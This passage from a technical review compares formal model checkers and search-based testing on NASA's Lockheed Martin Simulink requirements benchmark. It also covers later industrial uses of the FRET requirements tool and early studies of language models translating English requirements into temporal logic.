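The size of the formula seems to matter less. Neither tool could decide two whole-airplane requirements that used the template key with the longest formula, but the analysis succeeded when the team tried formulas of the same kind on a single component. For the whole airplane, the analysis failed on even the simplest invariants. In all, the team used modular analysis for 20 of the 69 formalized requirements. In the state machine, it attached contracts at three levels of the model.

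Modular analysis can give counterexamples that depend on inputs the rest of the airplane would never produce, as it did for AP-003c. This happens because Kind2 checks the isolated component under every combination of inputs, which also means that a proof holds in any system that contains the component.

### Square roots, cosines and false counterexamples

When a model contained a function that Kind2 could not handle, the team abstracted it by replacing it with constraints on its result. For the square root x = sqrt(y), the constraints were x · x = y and x ≥ 0. If y is not negative, exactly one real number satisfies both, so the abstraction loses only the effects of rounding. If y is negative, no real x satisfies them, and those executions are dropped from the analysis unnoticed.

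The square root abstraction let the team prove two requirements of the System Wide Integrity Monitor, the only two they proved for that problem. Abstractions also helped with the regulators and the Euler transformation.

Trigonometric functions are harder, because no simple equation defines them. The team gave only upper and lower bounds for their values. In one analysis of the Euler model, it required only that a cosine lie between −1 and 1. Kind2 then returned a counterexample in which cos(0) = 0, although the cosine of 0 is 1.

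With this kind of abstraction, a proof about the abstract model also holds for the real one. The real cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so every execution of the real model is also an execution of the abstract one. If M is the real model, M* the abstract model and φ the requirement, then M implies M*, so when no values satisfy M* ∧ ¬φ, none can satisfy M ∧ ¬φ. A violation found in the abstract model may not occur in the real one, however, because the abstract model also allows executions that the real model does not.

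Tighter bounds reduce the problem. If the angle always lies between 0 and 60 degrees, for instance, its cosine lies between 0.5 and 1, and Kind2 can no longer assign it 0. But any range still allows some false values. The safest test of a counterexample is to replay its inputs in Simulink, which computes the actual cosine.

This matters most for the Euler transformation, where Mavridou and colleagues list six of the seven formalized requirements as violated. At least one counterexample from that model was impossible, so the counterexamples for all six need to be replayed before the violations are attributed to the design. SLDV does not confirm or refute these violations, because in Bourbouh's 2019 results it proved one of the seven requirements and left the other six undecided.

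### The neural network

Neither Kind2 nor SLDV proved or disproved any of the four requirements for the neural network, which computes a number z from two inputs, x and y. The model comes with a table of reference values xt, yt and zt. NN-004 requires that for 200 seconds, whenever the inputs match the reference inputs, z differ from zt by no more than 0.01. The generated code counts 200 time steps, so it matches the English requirement only if the model takes one step per second.

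Bourbouh lists sums, products, branches and saturation blocks in the network. Saturation blocks cut a signal off at a lower and an upper limit. The network contains no trigonometry or square roots. Mavridou and colleagues say the saturation blocks, vectors and matrices made this model hard to analyze. The number of cases may be part of the difficulty. The input to a saturation block can be below, within or above its limits, so 20 blocks alone allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

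NN-004 may be easier to check by testing. The block list contains no delays, so the network's output depends only on its current inputs. If the reference table is fixed, an engineer can run the network once on each row and compare the results. This would cover every case in the requirement, although computer arithmetic differs slightly from the exact numbers that Kind2 uses. A requirement about all possible inputs would still need a proof.

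Mavridou and colleagues described the verification of machine-learned models as an open research area in 2020. Their results show the limits of two general-purpose checkers, but tools built for neural networks can do much more. By 2017, Reluplex, a solver from Stanford, had proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, and networks of that size are now standard test cases for such tools. The Lockheed Martin network should suit these tools because it has only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small squares and bound the output on each one. Proofs about other networks don't settle these four requirements, which remain undecided in the NASA study.

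## What the results say about formal methods in aerospace practice

Kind2 did not settle any requirements for three of the problems: the neural network, the Effector Blender and the guidance algorithm. But QVTrace, a commercial checker from the Canadian company QRA, refuted both of the guidance requirements it received, in an average of 0.12 seconds. An undecided result can therefore reflect the tool's limits as much as the problem's difficulty.

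### Two checkers and a search

Nejati and colleagues, two of whom worked at QRA, compared QVTrace with model testing, which runs a model on many inputs and looks for violations of its requirements. Their testing program scored each simulation against a requirement. If the requirement was that an error never exceed 0.1, the score would be 0.1 minus the largest error in the simulation, so a negative score would mean a violation. The program started from a random input and made 150 small changes in turn, keeping each one only if it lowered the score. The team ran this search 30 times for each requirement.

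The table compares their results with Kind2's, without their eleventh model, Two Tanks.

| Problem | Kind2: valid / invalid / undecided | QVTrace: valid / invalid / undecided | Testing: violations / requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tustin Integrator | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 5 |
| Effector Blender | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Euler Transformation | 1 / 6 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| System Wide Integrity Monitor | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
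| Control Loop Regulators | 1 / 5 / 4 | 0 / 9 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| Finite State Machine | 7 / 6 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 0 | 6 / 13 |
| Nonlinear Guidance Algorithm | 0 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Triplex Signal Monitor | 5 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 4 |
| Feedforward Neural Network | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| DeHavilland Beaver Autopilot | 5 / 3 / 0 | Could not load the model | 5 / 11 |
| Total | 23 / 23 / 18 | 22 / 20 / 7 | 29 / 60 |

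The teams split and formalized the requirements differently, and they may have had different versions of the models, so only whole problems can be compared, and the totals can't be used to rank the tools. In the autopilot row, Kind2's figures cover only the eight requirements on the roll autopilot.

The results agree most clearly on the state machine. Both checkers proved seven requirements and refuted six, and testing also found six violations. But two of the six turned up in only one test run out of 30. If the true chance of finding such a violation is 1 in 30 per run, another 30 runs would miss it about 36% of the time. The scoring may be the cause, because a true-or-false signal has only two possible scores, which don't show whether the search is getting closer to a violation. QVTrace refuted these requirements in an average of 0.18 seconds, while one test run took 3.6 minutes.

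Testing did better than either checker on the Effector Blender. Neither checker proved or refuted any of the three requirements, and QVTrace ran for 2.6 hours on one of them before stopping without a result. Testing found violations of two of the requirements, one of them in every run.

Testing also found five violations in the autopilot, three of them in every run. QVTrace could load that model only after the team removed the wind and replaced continuous calculations with discrete ones. Checking a requirement about flight in wind would mean little on the simplified model. Testing still depends on a correct formula, and the team's invariant for AP-003c misstated the requirement.

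### Two rows that conflict

On the Euler transformation, Kind2 refuted six of seven requirements, while QVTrace proved all eight and 240 test searches found no violations. Kind2's counterexamples were probably false, because the NASA team had replaced the trigonometric functions with loose bounds. The tests support this explanation, since simulation uses the actual sines and cosines. It is still an inference, because neither team compared its results on this problem with the other's, and different models or formulas could also explain the gap. If all six counterexamples are false, the NASA study's count of violations falls from 23 to 17.

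QVTrace may not have needed many facts about trigonometry. If the model and the requirement both contain cos(x), a checker can prove that they agree by treating cos(x) as the same unknown number in both places. That proof would be impossible under an abstraction that lets the two occurrences of cos(x) take different values.

For the regulators, Kind2 proved one of ten requirements, but in testing the model violated all ten in every run. If both teams had the same ten requirements, the proof contradicts the simulation results. However, Kind2 analyzed a discrete version of the model with some functions simplified, and the formulas may have differed too. An engineer who relies on a proof therefore has to know what the team changed before producing it.

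### What proof and testing each contribute

Testing found every violation that QVTrace found and nine more, but it could not establish that any requirement holds. After 240 searches of the Euler model, an engineer could say only that a violation seemed unlikely, whereas QVTrace proved each of the model's requirements in an average of 0.06 seconds.

Together the two methods settled 51 of the 60 requirements. Of the other nine, six belong to the autopilot, two to the neural network and one to the Effector Blender. Nejati and colleagues recommend running the checker first and testing whatever it can't handle. Their timings support this order, since thirty test runs, done one after another, take roughly two hours per requirement on most of these models and more than nine hours on the autopilot.

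The NASA study had no comparable testing stage. Fourteen of its 18 undecided requirements belong to the guidance algorithm, the Effector Blender and the regulators. On those three problems, testing found violations of 14 of the other team's 15 requirements. A few hours of testing would probably have settled some of the NASA study's undecided requirements.

### How far the NASA study can support claims about practice

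Mavridou and colleagues conclude that their tools make it significantly easier to write requirements and analyze models. They attribute much of this to automatic code generation and to checking components separately. They report that requirements fall into a few patterns. Their work also relied on a domain expert.

The evidence for a general claim about formal methods in aerospace practice is thin. Most of Mavridou's team had helped develop the tools, and the team did not report how many hours the work took. Nejati and colleagues had also formalized requirements for these problems, but neither team measured which approach took less effort or produced fewer mistakes. Comparison with Simulink Design Verifier, the most obvious rival, is difficult because both teams report that the MathWorks license forbids publishing empirical comparisons with it, although Bourbouh's 2019 slides include some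 of its results.

The problems are also benchmarks, and they don't reproduce the conditions of a certified aircraft program, where requirements change while engineers are still building the system and the developer has to satisfy a regulator. Certification can also require evidence that the verification tools are reliable, so a bug like Kind2's failure to detect the autopilot's algebraic loop would matter.

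Later users provide a better test of the claims. In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) describe what they believe is the first industrial use of FRET reported by people who had not helped develop it. Their industrial partner, United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, supplied 14 English requirements, 20 test cases and a Simulink model for the software controller of an airliner's turbofan engine.

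### Experts, and the people who wrote the requirements

One engine requirement is that "control objectives shall be satisfied" under sensor faults and while the controller tracks pilot commands. The first FRETish version turned each phrase into a true-or-false variable. This made the gaps obvious, because someone then had to define "sensorfaults".

The partner's test cases and answers supplied the definitions. A sensor fault meant a reading too far from its nominal value, or no reading at all. The control objectives were settling time, overshoot and steady-state error, so one requirement became three. The partner also revealed the conditions under which each requirement starts and stops applying, which the English versions had left out. Adding 28 more detailed requirements to the original 14 brought the total to 42.

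This took hour-long monthly meetings over ten months, with extra meetings as needed. Farrell and colleagues call the collaboration essential because they had misunderstood some of the original text. The NASA team had a control engineer but no co-author from Lockheed Martin. The team is right that a domain expert is necessary, but the engine project suggests the most useful expert is someone who has the authority to say what the requirements mean.

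Even then, errors can remain. One detailed engine requirement applies when the observed thrust equals V1, and part of its response is that the observed thrust equals V2. Under FRETish's "until" timing, the response has to hold from the moment the condition triggers, so on a literal reading the thrust would have to equal both values at once. Farrell and colleagues meant that the thrust changes from V1 to V2, and they acknowledge that the notation doesn't make this clear.

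### Patterns recur within projects

In the Lockheed Martin set, three quarters of the formalizations were invariants. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, review four projects in which the proportions were quite different:

| Project | Requirements in FRETish | Most common timing |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 42 | "Until" (28) |
| Mechanical lung ventilator | 121 | "At the next timepoint" (50) |
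| Inspection rover | 28 | "Always" and "eventually" (13 each) |
| Robot arm for grasping spent rocket stages | 20 | "Eventually" (17) |

None of the engine requirements used "always". Their main pattern relied on "until", which FRETish did not yet have at the time of the Lockheed Martin study, so that team could not have chosen it. More than half of the ventilator requirements applied only in a particular mode. In the Lockheed Martin set, only the autopilot had requirements of this kind.

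The 2025 paper in which Mavridou and colleagues added probabilities to FRET provides similar evidence. Five patterns covered 70% of the 334 requirements they expressed, most of which came from published research. But only three of the 21 requirements from RTX, an aerospace company, fit any of those five patterns. A third of RTX's requirements depended on a mode, compared with 4% overall, and the company's engineers were surprised that modes were so rare in the literature. This supports NASA's decision to let each project define its own templates, rather than the use of a short universal list.

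The counts for "eventually" need some caution, because FRET assumes that timing whenever a user leaves the field empty. All 14 original engine requirements omitted timing. One of them covers operating limits such as maximum shaft speed, and under FRET's default, an engine that exceeded the limit for ten minutes and then slowed down would comply. The detailed versions fixed this with "until", but an engineer who stopped at the first draft would have a formula much weaker than the English requirement.

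### Code generation and large models

In 2020, Mavridou and colleagues described generating verification code as very smooth. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues had more trouble on their engine project. Their 2021 paper, *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, says users still have to link names to signals and add the generated contracts to the Simulink model by hand. Because the tools don't always scale to complex requirements, the team also planned for engineers to build a separate formal model in parallel and analyze it with other methods.

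In their 2025 review, Farrell and colleagues report that they had difficulty producing contracts and attaching them to the engine model, apparently because of its size. They believe that FRET's developers have since improved this step. The review gives no Kind2 verdicts on the 42 requirements, so the project confirms that FRET is useful for clarifying requirements, but not that the full process from English requirements to proof works.

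The rover project, which had NASA co-authors, got further. The team checked the rover's 28 requirements with Kind2 and with Event-B, a method based on set theory and proof. They built the Event-B model for one component, the planner, to check properties that Kind2 could not verify. This fits the results for the Lockheed Martin autopilot. Component-level checking is the best supported of the NASA study's lessons, but it leaves open how to verify requirements for the complete system.

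Formal requirements can also be useful without a proof. For the robot arm, the team built monitors from the requirements by hand and ran them in simulation and on the physical equipment. The monitors exposed mistakes in the requirements, which the team then corrected.

### What users found easy and hard

The engine partner called FRET "very easy to use" and valued it for forcing people to think about what a requirement means. It also reported frequent small interface problems and wanted user-defined templates and machine-readable output.

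RTX's engineers had a similar view of the probabilistic version. They said it made formalization accessible to engineers with little background in formal methods and took little time to learn, but that conditions and modes require a deeper understanding than a novice's intuition provides. The NASA team had trouble with the same two fields in AP-003c.

All 21 RTX requirements could be expressed in the extended language, after about 30 hours of discussion over several months, or nearly an hour and a half per requirement. This is one of the few figures for effort in any of these projects, and it covers only the discussions.

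The missing feature users mention most is a way to write "for all". The engine team wanted one requirement to cover every sensor, and seven rover requirements needed extra variables as a substitute. Mode changes are also awkward to write, because "in nominal mode" can limit when a requirement applies but can't express a switch to another mode. The engine requirements also repeated the same definitions so often that a single change required editing many sentences by hand.

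These users were not typical engineers, since the engine partner's staff already knew other formal tools and RTX's staff had expertise in formal logic. The two companies are also related, as the 2025 review identifies the engine partner as Collins Aerospace, which belongs to RTX. NASA space projects had begun to use the tools by 2020, and their scientists asked for customizable patterns and for conditions that persist until some event. None of this was a trial with ordinary aerospace engineers learning FRETish under a deadline.

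### Language models as drafters

A language model could take over some of the drafting. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 English requirements from PURE, a public collection of requirements documents. Each model translated every requirement five times, which produced 450 formulas for the researchers to check by hand.

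GPT-5 mini wrote a correct formula in 63% of its attempts and GPT 5.2 in 83%, with the other four models in between. Given five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements. But someone has to recognize the correct formula, which takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to replace. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

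The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. For example, one requirement said the system should allow a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of attempts at it were correct. A typical wrong formula required the system to permit the override when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when either did. A checker would correctly prove that a system that always permitted the override satisfied this formula, even though that system would violate the English requirement.

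In their 2025 paper, Mavridou and colleagues discuss structured English as an intermediate step between a language model and a formula. This is attractive because an engineer can read a FRETish sentence and try it in FRET's simulator, and FRET's translation into logic has been extensively tested. But a fluent sentence can still contain the wrong condition, or "when" where the engineer meant "whenever". *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) lists ambiguity and verification among the remaining problems.

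The Lockheed Martin requirements would make a good test for such models, because NASA's formulas and the Simulink models are available for comparison. Newcomb and Ochoa did not use these requirements. Any such test would need to allow for the possibility that the published answers were in a model's training data. Even a perfect translator could not correctly translate some of the requirements as written. For an ambiguous one such as FSM-001, the best response would be to ask its author for clarification.

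### New uses for the old models

Researchers continue to use the benchmark for other purposes. In 2021, one team used it to test realizability checking and another used it to generate assumptions about a component's environment. Yusuf and Gaaloul also seem to use the models in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (2026). Their examples include a "Neural Network" with 699 blocks and a "Nonlinear Guidance" model with 355, the same names and sizes as in the NASA study. They cite that study, so reuse is very likely, although they don't name Lockheed Martin as the source of either model.

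Yusuf and Gaaloul compared 31 traditional controllers with 31 AI-enabled ones, which contain a learned or fuzzy-logic component. They found blocks that enforce limits, such as saturation blocks, in ten of the traditional controllers but only four of the AI-enabled ones. They conclude that AI-enabled designs move safety constraints out of the visible model and into training, where a reviewer can't inspect them.

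That conclusion depends heavily on the 23 AI-enabled controllers that use reinforcement learning, which share nearly the same standard structure and have no limiting block. Four of the other eight AI-enabled controllers have one, a higher proportion than among the traditional controllers. The concern is still reasonable for the reinforcement-learning designs. A saturation block on an output guarantees that the output stays within its limits, so a checker can prove this easily. Without the block, the proof requires analyzing the learned component itself.
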